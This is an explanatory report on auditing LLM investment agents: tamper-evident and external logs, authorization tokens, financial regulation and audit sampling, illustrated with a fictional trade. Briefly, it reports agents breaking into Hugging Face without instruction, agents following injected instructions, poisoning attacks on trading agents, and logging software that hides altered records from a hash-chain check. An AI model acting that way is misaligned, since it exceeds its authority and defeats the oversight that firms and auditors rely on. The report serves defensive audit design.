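Anyone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The remedy is to regularly store the latest hash with someone outside the firm. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an auditor has to trust the operator if the operator also runs the append-only log.

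Deleting the latest entries from a hash chain is easier still. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports a test that detected altered entries and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Keeping a copy of the latest hash and entry number outside the log would reveal the deletion of any entry up to that one.

A hash cannot reveal an entry that was false when the software wrote it, or an event the software never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay*. In 14 runs, they made the software that operates a coding agent leave out one of the model's replies, and in 14 others they made it insert a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in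 all 28 runs.

Gaps also occur without sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs in one set, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, produced records that looked complete but lacked some of the model's tool calls. It rejected replies that contained several calls at once, or a call with an invalid argument, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

Dai and colleagues found these gaps because they also kept a log outside the agent's software. When they compared the two logs on a set of runs with rules fixed in advance, they detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and had no false alarms on 84 clean records. Language models given only the agent's own record did much worse on another set. One detected 49% of alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of clean records, while another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%.

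These were coding tasks, but the method suits trading because brokers and data vendors already keep some of the records, and a model vendor may have the prompts and responses. Usually no one outside the firm has a copy of the agent's memory, so the firm needs a separate service that logs each change to memory as it happens.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the agent's own software. A firm that builds on such a framework should therefore expect to add the second log itself.

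Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, derive a rule for what an auditor may conclude. For example, one confirmed breach contradicts the claim that every order in March respected the 20% limit. To support the claim, the auditor needs a passed check for each order and evidence that no order is missing, such as the broker's complete list. In every other case, the claim is undecidable. A signed log from the agent cannot support the claim by itself, because it would look the same if the agent had left out a forbidden order.

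### Tying an order to a permission

A log entry that reads "user confirmed" is weak evidence of permission. The agent's software may have written the entry, and it may not state what the user confirmed. A manager who agreed to "buy the stock" on day 12 may not have agreed to buy 5,000 shares at $40. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore distinguishes a confirmation in the agent's interface from permission that a separate system grants for specified actions.

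Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, build such grants into the order process.

1. The model submits an intent with fixed fields, such as the asset, the action and the amount. It cannot place an order itself.
2. A separate program that contains no language model checks the intent against the mandate, the current policy, the state of the account and any approvals required.
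3. If the intent passes, the program issues a signed token that expires soon, works once and contains a hash of the exact intent. Every approval or refusal gets a reason code.
4. The software that connects to the broker accepts only an order that matches the token, and then marks the token as used.

If the agent changed 5,000 shares to 6,000 after the check, the hash would no longer match. If it sent the same order twice, the second attempt would fail. The reason code records why the system allowed the order, separately from the agent's rationale for placing it.

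Gong and colleagues tried the design on 48 constructed cases, 12 in each of four areas of finance. Thirty-six were attempts to carry out an unauthorized action, eight were valid requests, and four tested what happened when a service was paid for but never delivered.

| Design | Unauthorized actions accepted | Valid requests accepted | Evidence fields filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with direct access | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 38.5% |
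| Checks inside the agent's own software | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 53.8% |
| Separate authorization | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 100% |

The zero result is weak evidence of safety in practice. The tests involved no language model, and Gong and colleagues wrote all three designs. The 36 attempts were nine scenarios repeated in four areas, and the repetition adds little evidence because software that always rejects a mismatched token will reject it in every area. The tests also left out stolen keys and faults in the authorization program.

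The checks in the middle row stopped orders that were too large or lacked an approval, but let through orders that relied on an outdated policy, followed injected instructions, changed after the check or repeated an earlier order. An auditor can test a real system with the same four kinds of order.

A token proves that the system gave permission under the rules in force, but not that the rules were sensible or that the person who approved them understood them.

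### The record for day 12

In the fictional record below, the account held none of these shares before the purchase. The last column uses the ranking by Ren and colleagues.

| Field | Entry | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Window D12-1, day 12, 10:30; all other entries carry this identifier | Internal record |
| Inputs | Price of $40.00 at 10:29; the passages of a company announcement that reached the model, with their arrival times | Internal record; external confirmation if the publisher's and data vendor's copies match |
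| Notes retrieved | "Orders are growing", written on day 9, with a link to its source | Internal record |
| Account before the trade | Value of $1,000,000; no shares in this company | External confirmation from the broker |
| Model and configuration | Model name returned by the vendor; prompt version, tools and settings sent | Internal record |
| Rationale | "The price does not yet reflect the growth in orders"; 75% confidence | The agent's own account |
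| Intent | Buy 5,000 shares at no more than $40 | Internal record |
| Limit check | 5,000 × $40 = $200,000, or 20% of the account; mandate version 3 allows up to and including 20% | Internal record that the auditor can re-perform |
| Permission | Single-use token for this order, under a mandate that the portfolio manager approved on day 1 | Internal record from a system that the agent cannot change |
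| Human intervention on day 12 | None | Internal record |
| Order | Buy 5,000 shares at no more than $40, received at 10:34 | External confirmation from the broker |
| Fill | 3,200 shares at $40, for $128,000; the other 1,800 expired at the close | External confirmation from the broker |
| Memory after the trade | "Bought 5,000 shares at $40" | The agent's own account, contradicted by the broker |
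| Reconciliation | Memory shows 5,000 shares and the broker 3,200; the difference is 1,800 shares, or $72,000 | Re-performance against an external record |

The record needs the maximum price as well as the number of shares, because at $40.01 a share the order would have cost $200,050 and broken the limit. It also needs the exact wording of the mandate, because an order for exactly 20% would break a rule that required positions to stay below 20%. The partial fill left the position at 12.8% of the account, but the system had to authorize the order before anyone knew how much of it would fill.

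Without the broker's entries, this record would look sound, because the intent, the permission and the memory all show 5,000 shares. But all three repeat the number the agent intended to buy, so their agreement doesn't confirm what the account owned. The false memory entry is still worth keeping because it shows what the agent would read in the next window. Correcting the log afterwards would remove the explanation for any later mistake the entry caused.

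The entry "none" under human intervention is also deliberate, because a blank could mean either that nobody intervened or that the system failed to record an intervention. Khatchadourian makes the same distinction for tool calls, where an empty list is evidence that the agent used no tools only if the logging worked.

The model entry is weaker than it looks, since a vendor can change a model and keep its name.

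### What complete records cost

An agent that trades a few times a day needs little storage for its records. If each window has 30 steps and each step sends the model 50,000 tokens, or roughly 200 kilobytes of text, the agent produces 6 megabytes per window and about 4.5 gigabytes a year with three windows a day. An agent that ran every minute of a 6.5-hour trading day would produce about 590 gigabytes a year. Much of this is repetition, because each step usually sends the earlier text again. A system can store each document once and refer to it by its hash, as long as it also records the order in which the model received everything.

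**Confidentiality** is a harder problem, because a complete record can reveal a firm's strategy, positions and client details. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and lets the firm disclose single events to an auditor. Gong and colleagues suggest giving outsiders only the hashes. However, an outsider can still discover a short, predictable entry, such as an order size, by hashing every likely value and looking for a match. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this.

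Firms may also have to delete personal data while the law requires them to keep other records. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so an auditor can still verify the chain. The auditor can confirm that a decision took place and how it ended, but can no longer check the erased inputs.

**Licensed data** can also leave a gap in the record. A contract with a news or data vendor may limit how long the firm can keep an article or who else may see it. In that case, the firm can keep the article's identifier, arrival time and hash, and ask the vendor for the text during an audit. If the vendor has since revised the article, the firm can use the hash to detect the change but not to recover what the agent read. The right to keep passages that informed actual trades is worth negotiating before the agent starts work.

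Some vendors return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none at all, and the firm can't control this. The record should state whether it contains the full reasoning, a summary, or neither. Even the full text would be only the agent's own account of its decision, so a firm that has to choose should put more effort into preserving the exact inputs and settings, which make it possible to rerun the decision.

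**Editable logs** are the easiest of these problems to avoid. An agent needs to edit its working memory to drop outdated beliefs, but it does not need to edit the history of those changes. A separate service can save the old note, the new note and the time of each change, and give the agent no permission to alter that history. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) applies this separation to decisions. Agents only propose actions, and the component that accepts or refuses them writes one entry for each proposal. The refusals are worth keeping because they show when an agent repeatedly tries to exceed its limit, which its executed trades do not.

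## What financial rules require and who is responsible

Keeping a record of every prompt, memory change and refused order is good practice, but the law requires only some of these records. Regulators have written little specifically for LLM investment agents, so owners have to work from older rules about orders, supervision and advice. These rules place duties on people and firms, not on software, and which duties apply depends on who runs the agent.

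| Who runs the agent | Who answers for its orders | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A bank, broker or other trading firm | The firm | Test the agent, limit and monitor its orders, keep order records |
| An investment adviser | The adviser | Act in the client's best interest, keep records of advice and orders |
| A customer whose own AI assistant trades through a broker | Unsettled between the customer, the broker and the AI developer | The broker must still handle and record the orders properly |

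### Firms that trade for themselves or their clients

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets the strictest limits on an agent's orders in its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. A broker with access to an exchange must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an apparently mistaken price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must manage these controls itself and review them every year. The rule applies whether a person, a conventional algorithm or an LLM chose the trade. A check for duplicates might have stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro's repeated trades in LIVEMACE. An instruction in the agent's prompt would probably not count as a control, because a model can miscalculate a limit.

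These controls catch orders that look wrong in themselves, but they would let through a normal-sized purchase that the agent made because of a false earnings figure. Preventing such purchases is a matter of supervision. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, covers supervision in general terms, requiring each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) confirms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

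The same report warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user meant to give them, and that long chains of reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. FINRA says firms "may wish to consider" where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and how to restrict them. Ignoring these suggestions does not in itself break a rule, but a firm that did so would struggle to defend its supervision if the agent then exceeded its authority.

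*FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, argues that a firm's duties change materially once an AI system can act as well as generate text. FINRA's wording better supports the narrower reading that the duties stay the same but the firm needs different procedures to meet them. FINRA found that summarizing documents was its members' most common use of generative AI, but InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms are exploring agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders. FINRA's report for 2027 calls for tighter controls on AI, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

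**Banks** have even less guidance on LLM agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as OCC Bulletin 2026-13.

Excluding agents from SR 26-2 has limited effect. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the footnote that excludes agents, a bank's own risk management should still determine suitable controls for them. Regulators can also act against unsafe or unsound practices whatever the technology.

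The guidance can cover one part of a trading system but not another. In CLQT, a conventional optimizer turned the LLM's proposals into a portfolio. At a large bank, the optimizer would normally count as a model under SR 26-2, but the LLM that supplied its inputs would not. A bank that validated only the optimizer could approve a system that calculates correctly from invented figures. The principles for vendor products would help if the bank chose to apply them to the LLM too, because they call for validation and continued monitoring even when the vendor withholds its code and data.

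Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk* notes that US bank regulators promised to request public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". In July, the regulators were still planning the request, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Other countries define models more broadly. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 covers methods with qualitative inputs and outputs. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. Canada's Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods. An agent that a bank runs in New York, London and Toronto could therefore fall outside the American guidance, but probably within the British guidance and clearly within the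 Canadian guidance. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that also cover AI agents.

### European rules on algorithmic trading

The European Union regulates algorithmic trading as an activity, so its rules apply whether or not the agent counts as a model. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity, with limited or no human intervention. An LLM agent that chooses and places its own trades fits this definition. If an employee approves every order, whether the definition applies depends on how much that employee actually decides.

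An investment firm that trades this way must follow RTS 6, the technical standard whose rules on testing and reconciliation came up earlier. Its other demands include:

- limits on the price, value and volume of each order before it goes out
- monitoring in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event
- the ability to cancel all unexecuted orders at once
- a yearly self-assessment and validation of the firm's trading systems.

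Ordinary software can easily meet the five-second limit, but a second LLM monitoring the first often could not, because a model may take up to 30 seconds to respond.

The testing rule is harder to satisfy. A firm must establish that its algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner, and one successful test shows little about an agent that may decide differently next time. Replaying the test repeatedly and reporting the failure rate would give better evidence, but RTS 6 does not specify how many runs are enough.

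RTS 6 also requires a firm to record when each material change to its trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what changed. The firm cannot complete that record if a vendor changes a hosted model without telling it, but it is still fully responsible for software it buys from others. Ren and colleagues report that a supervisory briefing from the EU regulator ESMA repeats this responsibility for third-party algorithms and extends its expectations on governance and explainability to AI. The firm therefore has good reason to have its contract require the vendor to give notice of model changes, and to test for changes the vendor doesn't announce.

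The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically (Article 12) and their providers to keep those logs for at least six months (Article 19). However, its list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading. The financial uses it covers are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. A bank's system for approving personal loans may therefore be subject to a statutory logging requirement that does not apply to its share-trading agent, even if the agent handles far larger sums.

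### Advisers who use an agent

An American investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to serve the client's best interest and not put its own interest first. The adviser needs a reasonable understanding of the client's circumstances and a reasonable basis for the advice. Delegating the analysis to an agent does not transfer this duty to the agent or its vendor.

If the agent that misread a 10-for-1 share split as a 90% loss had sold a client's shares for that reason, the adviser could not have defended the sale by blaming the model. The client's case would have depended on what the adviser had done to prevent such errors. SEC rules require advisers to adopt written compliance procedures and review them at least once a year, so the lack of a check on share counts could also be a compliance failure.

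In a November 2024 circular, Hong Kong's securities regulator classed the use of generative AI for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and called for a person to check the output before it reaches the client. That works for an agent that drafts advice. It is harder to apply to one that trades on a client's behalf several times a day, because a person would have to review every order.

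**Advertised results.** Under the SEC's marketing rule, an adviser that advertises a backtest must give the audience enough information to understand its assumptions, risks and limitations. The adviser must also keep the records needed to show how it calculated the advertised return. It can usually do this without mentioning other versions of the agent that it tried and abandoned. An auditor may therefore lack the data on those versions needed to calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio, even if the adviser has complied with the recordkeeping rule.

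The SEC has not given advisers a set of rules specifically for agents. *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for one.

### Customers who connect their own assistant

In 2026, several brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Public started on 31 March, Robinhood launched Agentic Trading for shares on 27 May and soon added options, and Coinbase for Agents followed on 11 June. The German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to AI assistants, which can analyse a customer's portfolio and initiate trades.

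Robinhood classifies connected agents as third-party tools and says it does not control, supervise or audit them. Coinbase lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments within limits the customer sets. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) describes safeguards that are becoming common: caps on order size, blocks on withdrawals, a ban on leveraged trades, and human approval before the agent sells long-term holdings. These safeguards limit how much an agent can lose or move, but they cannot ensure that it understood what the customer wanted.

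A customer who tells an assistant to "reduce my exposure if volatility rises dramatically" might mean selling a tenth of the shares after a crash, but the assistant might sell all of them after two bad days. Either order would be valid, and the broker would see an authenticated request from an agent with the customer's permission.

The customer would probably have to bear the loss first and then try to recover part of it from someone else. In a claim against the broker, the customer could look to the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which protects retail customers when a broker makes a recommendation. But if the assistant chose the trade, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. The broker would still owe duties about how it executed the order, but these would be of little help to a customer who did not want to sell.

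A claim against the developer raises the question of whether it is an investment adviser. US law treats a person as one if they are in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can argue that it sells software and that the customer wrote the instruction. The customer can reply that the assistant read the account, selected the shares and placed the order, which looks much more like personal advice than a newspaper column does. The answer might also be different for a product that its developer promotes for trading.

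The evidence about a trade is also divided. The broker has the order, the developer may have the conversation and the model's output, and the customer may have only an on-screen summary. RTS 6 does not solve this problem in Europe because it applies to investment firms, not to a private person who connects an assistant to a broker. A customer who may want to dispute a trade should therefore save the instruction, the limits and the assistant's replies before anything goes wrong.

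### What lawmakers asked the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about these products. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked for written answers by 31 July. The questions that matter most for responsibility are these:

- Does a customer's choice of an outside agent reduce any of the broker's duties, including supervision and recordkeeping?
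- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker or adviser?
- Must the developer act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records of its recommendations?
- Has the SEC required or recommended safeguards such as position limits, approval steps and transaction logs?
- Does the SEC have enough legal authority, or does Congress need to act?

The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on hallucinated or manipulated information. They urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which it withdrew in June 2025.

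No answer to the letter appears to be public. The closest statement came before the letter, in May, when SEC chairman Atkins (2026) said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and for telling investors how they use them. This does little to settle who is responsible for a connected assistant, because Robinhood maintains that the customer, not Robinhood, deployed it.

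Later statements have been about AI in general. In October, the SEC (2026) included "super intelligence and other advanced technologies" among its examination priorities for fiscal 2027. Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Hunter also cites a law firm's observation that the emphasis has moved from firms' claims about their AI to their defenses against AI-enabled threats, such as faked voices. Defending against these threats is a different problem from preventing bad trades by an authorized agent.

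The SEC scheduled a public roundtable on AI and machine-readable data for 9 November, according to AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency has had only two commissioners since 2 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

### Which records a firm must keep

The rules are clear about orders. The table gives the minimum periods for which firms must keep the most relevant records.

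| Rule | Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4, for brokers | Trade journals and ledgers | 6 years |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, for brokers | Order records and business communications | 3 years |
| SEC Rule 204-2, for advisers | Order records and written communications about advice or orders | 5 years |
| EU markets regulation (MiFIR), for investment firms | Data on orders and transactions | 5 years |
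| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs of high-risk AI systems, which do not include trading agents | 6 months |

No comparable rule settles what happens to the material that led to an order. The fictional purchase on day 12 shows where the rules become unclear for an American broker or adviser.

| Part of the day 12 record | Must the firm keep it? |
|---|---|
| The order for 5,000 shares, with its time and account | Yes |
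| The fill of 3,200 shares | Yes |
| An email in which a manager approved the order | Yes |
| The prompt sent to the model | Unsettled |
| The passages of the company announcement that reached the model | Unsettled |
| The note "orders are growing", and any later change to it | Unsettled |
| The agent's rationale | Yes if the firm sends it to a client, otherwise unsettled |

The uncertainty comes from the word "communications". Brokers must keep communications that relate to their business, including internal memos. If an analyst sent a trader the agent's rationale as a memo, the firm would have to keep it, so it seems odd that the firm could delete the same text when one program passes it to another. But no rule has ever required a firm to record a trader's private thoughts, and a firm could argue that a model's intermediate reasoning is more like those thoughts than like a memo.

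The rule for advisers covers written communications that an adviser sends or receives about placing an order. Read literally, it might cover a prompt to a vendor's model and the reply, since both pass between the firm and the vendor. It might not cover the same prompt to a model on the adviser's own computer, because that prompt never leaves the firm. Probably no one intended the duty to depend on where the model runs.

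In its 2026 report, FINRA writes that monitoring "may include" storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use. FINRA offers these as suggestions for supervision and does not establish whether Rule 17a-4 already requires some of them.

Recordkeeping rules matter most for the agent's memory. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with a complete, time-stamped history of changes and deletions. If an agent's notes are business records, a system that replaces old notes without keeping that history breaks the rule, even if it saves every order.

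European rules require slightly more information about the decision itself. When an algorithm makes an investment decision, the firm's transaction report must identify the algorithm. An auditor would then know which agent made the decision, but not what the agent had read that day.

Until a regulator decides, the cautious course is for firms to keep prompts, retrieved passages, memory changes and rationales for as long as they keep the record of the resulting order. The main drawback is that an opponent could later use the stored reasoning in court, which gives some firms a motive to keep less. But a firm that deletes this reasoning may be unable to show that a losing trade was reasonable.

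### Whether existing duties are enough

Atkins makes the main case against special rules for AI. He sees AI as one of a long line of tools, from the telegraph and ticker tape to the electronic order book, that each seemed at the time to require wholly new safeguards. A rule that made today's technology the standard would become outdated. A law that holds firms responsible for outcomes would still apply if the next agent used something other than an LLM.

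This argument is strong for trading firms and advisers, because a regulated party is responsible for every order and cannot blame the software. Relying on existing rules is also faster than waiting years for a new one, since a broker that connected an agent today would already have to limit and record its orders.

The argument is weaker when no regulated person or firm made the decision, because even a technology-neutral duty applies only to certain people and firms. Foster and Sherman point out that the developers of these agents have so far operated largely outside securities regulation.

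Intent is a further difficulty because US law on securities fraud generally requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or something close to it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without human instruction in July 2026, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime. For example, an agent might learn to profit by placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they fill, which its owner may not have intended. Regulators could still pursue a firm for poor supervision, but that is a different charge from fraud, and a private customer has no supervisory duty.

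Atkins's own historical example is also consistent with writing new rules. He praises the SEC for letting electronic trading systems develop in the 1990s under case-by-case guidance, but that period ended when the SEC adopted Regulation ATS, a framework written specifically for those systems.

The gaps are narrow enough that a regulator could fill them without a general law on AI agents. It could define which prompts, inputs and memory changes count as records, and decide who must keep the customer's instruction when the assistant and the broker are separate companies.

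In India, a February 2025 circular from the securities regulator, SEBI, requires brokers to tag retail customers' algorithmic orders with an identifier from the exchange. Brokers also remain responsible for handling customers' complaints. If users cannot see or reproduce an algorithm's logic, its provider must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on it. An LLM agent's logic is hidden in this way, but SEBI wrote the rule for providers who sell a particular strategy, so it fits less well when a customer asks a general-purpose assistant to invent one.

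## Carrying out an audit

An auditor has to establish what the agent was allowed to do, what it did, and whether its owner should keep using it. With good records and the tests described so far, the work can go in this order:

1. Fix the scope and the agent's mandate, and define a failure before looking at any decisions.
2. Confirm which versions of the model, prompt and tools ran, and when.
3. Reconcile the agent's book with the broker's records for every day of the period.
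4. Choose a sample of decisions.
5. Test the data, reasons, permission and repeatability of each sampled decision.
6. Trace every error back to its source and forward to the decisions it affected.
7. Grade the findings.
8. Decide whether the agent may continue, and on what terms.

Reconciliation comes before sampling because an auditor who doesn't know what the account held can't judge whether a sale was sensible.

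### Scope, versions and the book

An audit should cover the agent as the firm runs it, since the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) identifies a deployed agent by its model and version, the software around the model, its tools, credentials and hosting, the person accountable for it, and the dates when this configuration was in use.

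The auditor then turns the mandate into rules that a decision can pass or fail. "No stock may exceed 20% of the account" does not specify whether the limit applies only when the agent buys or also when a price rise pushes a holding above 20%. The mandate may also not mention short selling (selling borrowed shares and buying them back later). The auditor should settle such points with the owner before checking any decisions, because afterwards both sides will be tempted by the reading that suits the result.

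The auditor confirms the versions by comparing the firm's documents with the settings actually in use. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a policy that gives an agent read-only access when its credential also lets it make changes. If the model, prompt or tools changed during the period, the auditor should sample the decisions before and after the change separately, because a lack of errors under the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

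### How many decisions to review

If an agent fails in a share p of its decisions, the chance that n independent decisions contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 60 sampled decisions contain no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. An agent failing at that rate would still fail in about 12 of 246 windows.

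| Independent decisions reviewed | Failures found | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance. Someone who finds a failure and keeps adding decisions until the bound looks acceptable will pass too many bad agents.

With many failures, a range is more useful than an upper bound. Liu and colleagues found evidence gaps in 41 of GPT-6 Sol's 96 trades, or 43%. The approximate 95% range is

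p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n],

which gives 33% to 53%. The reviewers checked all 96 trades, so for that account the 43% has no sampling error. The range applies to a prediction about further trades of the same kind.

Both calculations assume independent decisions, but decisions in one trajectory share positions, notes and often the same news, so their errors tend to cluster. A standard correction for samples taken in groups is

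effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of decisions from each group and ρ measures how alike decisions in a group are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the 60 decisions consist of five from each of 12 weeks. If ρ is 0.25, they are worth 30 independent decisions, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 9.5%. If all the decisions in a week pass or fail together, they are worth only 12, and the bound is 22%.

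An auditor can estimate ρ only after finding some failures, so a sample with no failures cannot show whether its decisions were alike. The auditor can reduce this risk by spreading the sample over many weeks, and over several accounts if the agent runs more than one. Liu and colleagues ran each model on one account, so the true range for GPT-6 Sol is probably wider than 33% to 53%.

### Which decisions to review

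An auditor needs a random sample to estimate the failure rate fairly, but the sample can easily miss the decisions that matter most. If an agent ran 246 windows and the auditor picks 60 at random, each window has a 24% chance of being chosen. The auditor should therefore also review all the largest orders, where an error costs the most, and all the unusual ones, such as orders that the agent changed after a rejection or the first trades after a version change.

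The sample should also include decisions that lost no money. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, a study described by Ren and colleagues, attackers manipulated teams of trading agents. The median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a firm that investigated only its losses would have missed at least half of the successful attacks. The sample should also include windows in which the agent held, because a hold may result from a failed run or from the agent wrongly thinking it could not afford a purchase.

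The auditor must keep the specially chosen decisions apart when calculating the overall rate. Suppose an agent placed 20 large orders, all of which the auditor reviews, and 5 fail. The auditor also reviews 60 of the other 226 windows, and 3 fail. Pooling the two groups gives 8 failures in 80, or 10%. The correct estimate gives each group its real weight:

(20 × 25% + 226 × 5%) / 246 = 6.6%.

### What happened after day 12

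The fictional agent ordered 5,000 shares on day 12, received 3,200, but stored a note that it had bought 5,000. Suppose it decides on day 15 to sell half its holding and on day 20 to sell the rest.

| Day | What happened | Holding in the agent's notes | Holding at the broker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Ordered 5,000 shares, received 3,200 | 5,000 | 3,200 | 1,800 |
| 15 | Sold 2,500 | 2,500 | 700 | 1,800 |
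| 20 | Sold the "remaining" 2,500 | 0 | −1,800 | 1,800 |

After day 20 the account is short 1,800 shares, but the agent's notes show no position, so the agent has no reason to monitor the stock. The account loses $1,800 for every $1 rise in the share price, and there is no limit to how far the price can rise.

Daily reconciliation after the close would have caught the error on day 12. At midday, the 3,200 shares received and the 1,800 still on order added up to 5,000, so a comparison would have shown no error. By the close, the unfilled part of the order had expired, and the 5,000 shares the agent had recorded no longer matched the broker's 3,200. Comparing cash would have shown the same gap, worth $72,000. If the system had blocked trades in that stock until someone corrected the note, neither of the later sales would have gone wrong.

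The example assumes a broker that allows short selling. A broker that prohibits it would have rejected the day 20 order and exposed the error then, but it would have accepted the day 15 sale because the account still held enough shares.

The auditor **traces backward** from the short position. The agent based its day 20 order on a note that 2,500 shares remained. It had calculated that number by subtracting the day 15 sale from the 5,000 shares recorded in its day 12 note. The broker's confirmation shows that the day 12 note was false when the agent wrote it, because the agent had recorded the quantity it ordered instead of the quantity it received.

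**Tracing forward**, the auditor looks for every decision that used the false figure:

- Any decision from day 12 to day 15 not to buy more of the stock. The agent believed it was at its 20% limit, but the position was 12.8% of the account.
- Any decision about other investments in which the agent worked out its cash from its notes. It had $72,000 more than it thought.
- The day 15 sale. The agent meant to sell half its shares, or 1,600 of the 3,200, and sold 78% of them.
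- The day 20 sale.
- Every decision after day 20 until someone corrects the account. If the agent now reads its cash from the broker, it may treat the extra $72,000 as free to spend, although the account has to buy back 1,800 shares.

A bond trade on day 17 needs no review if the log shows that neither the note nor any figure derived from it reached the model. But the auditor should check every other partly filled order in the period, because the same fault may have left false records of holdings in other stocks that the agent has not yet tried to sell.

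According to Ren and colleagues, studies have measured the damage that faults cause in trading agents, but none has tested whether a reviewer could afterwards find the fault and all the decisions it affected. They suggest inserting known faults, then counting how many affected decisions a reviewer finds and how many sound ones the reviewer wrongly flags. A firm can try this on a copy of its own records before it needs the method for a real audit.

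### Grading the findings and deciding on continued use

The grade should depend on the harm an error could have done, because its actual cost depends partly on luck. If the share price had fallen by $3 after day 20, the unintended short position would have made $5,400, but the fault would have been just as serious.

The fictional audit has three critical findings: the agent records orders as if they had filled completely, nobody reconciled the account, and no control stopped the agent from selling more shares than it had. Any of them could cause large losses again. The false holding in the day 15 rationale results from the first fault, so counting it separately would exaggerate the number of problems. If the log does not show which model version ran on day 15, the auditor should list that question as undecidable.

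Besides keeping the agent running or switching it off, an owner can give it smaller limits or let it only propose trades for a person to approve. In this case, the owner should stop all new orders and have a person close the short position, because switching off an agent leaves its positions open. The owner should then test the repaired agent with partly filled orders. A simulator that fills every order completely, as AStockArena's does, would not have exposed this fault.

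### Can a language model do the review?

An agent that trades several times a day makes more decisions than most firms can pay people to read. AStockArena provides the best evidence on whether a model could read them instead. Two of the researchers labelled the trades independently, then settled their disagreements with help from two outside practitioners. GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra labelled the same trades, and the table shows how often the labels matched.

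| Check | The two researchers with each other | GPT-6 Pro with the final human labels | GPT-6 Astra with the final human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 95.8% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| Key facts | 97.1% | 98.4% | 96.1% |
| Account statements | 95.7% | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| Continuity | 94.5% | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| Average | 95.8% | 93.8% | 91.6% |

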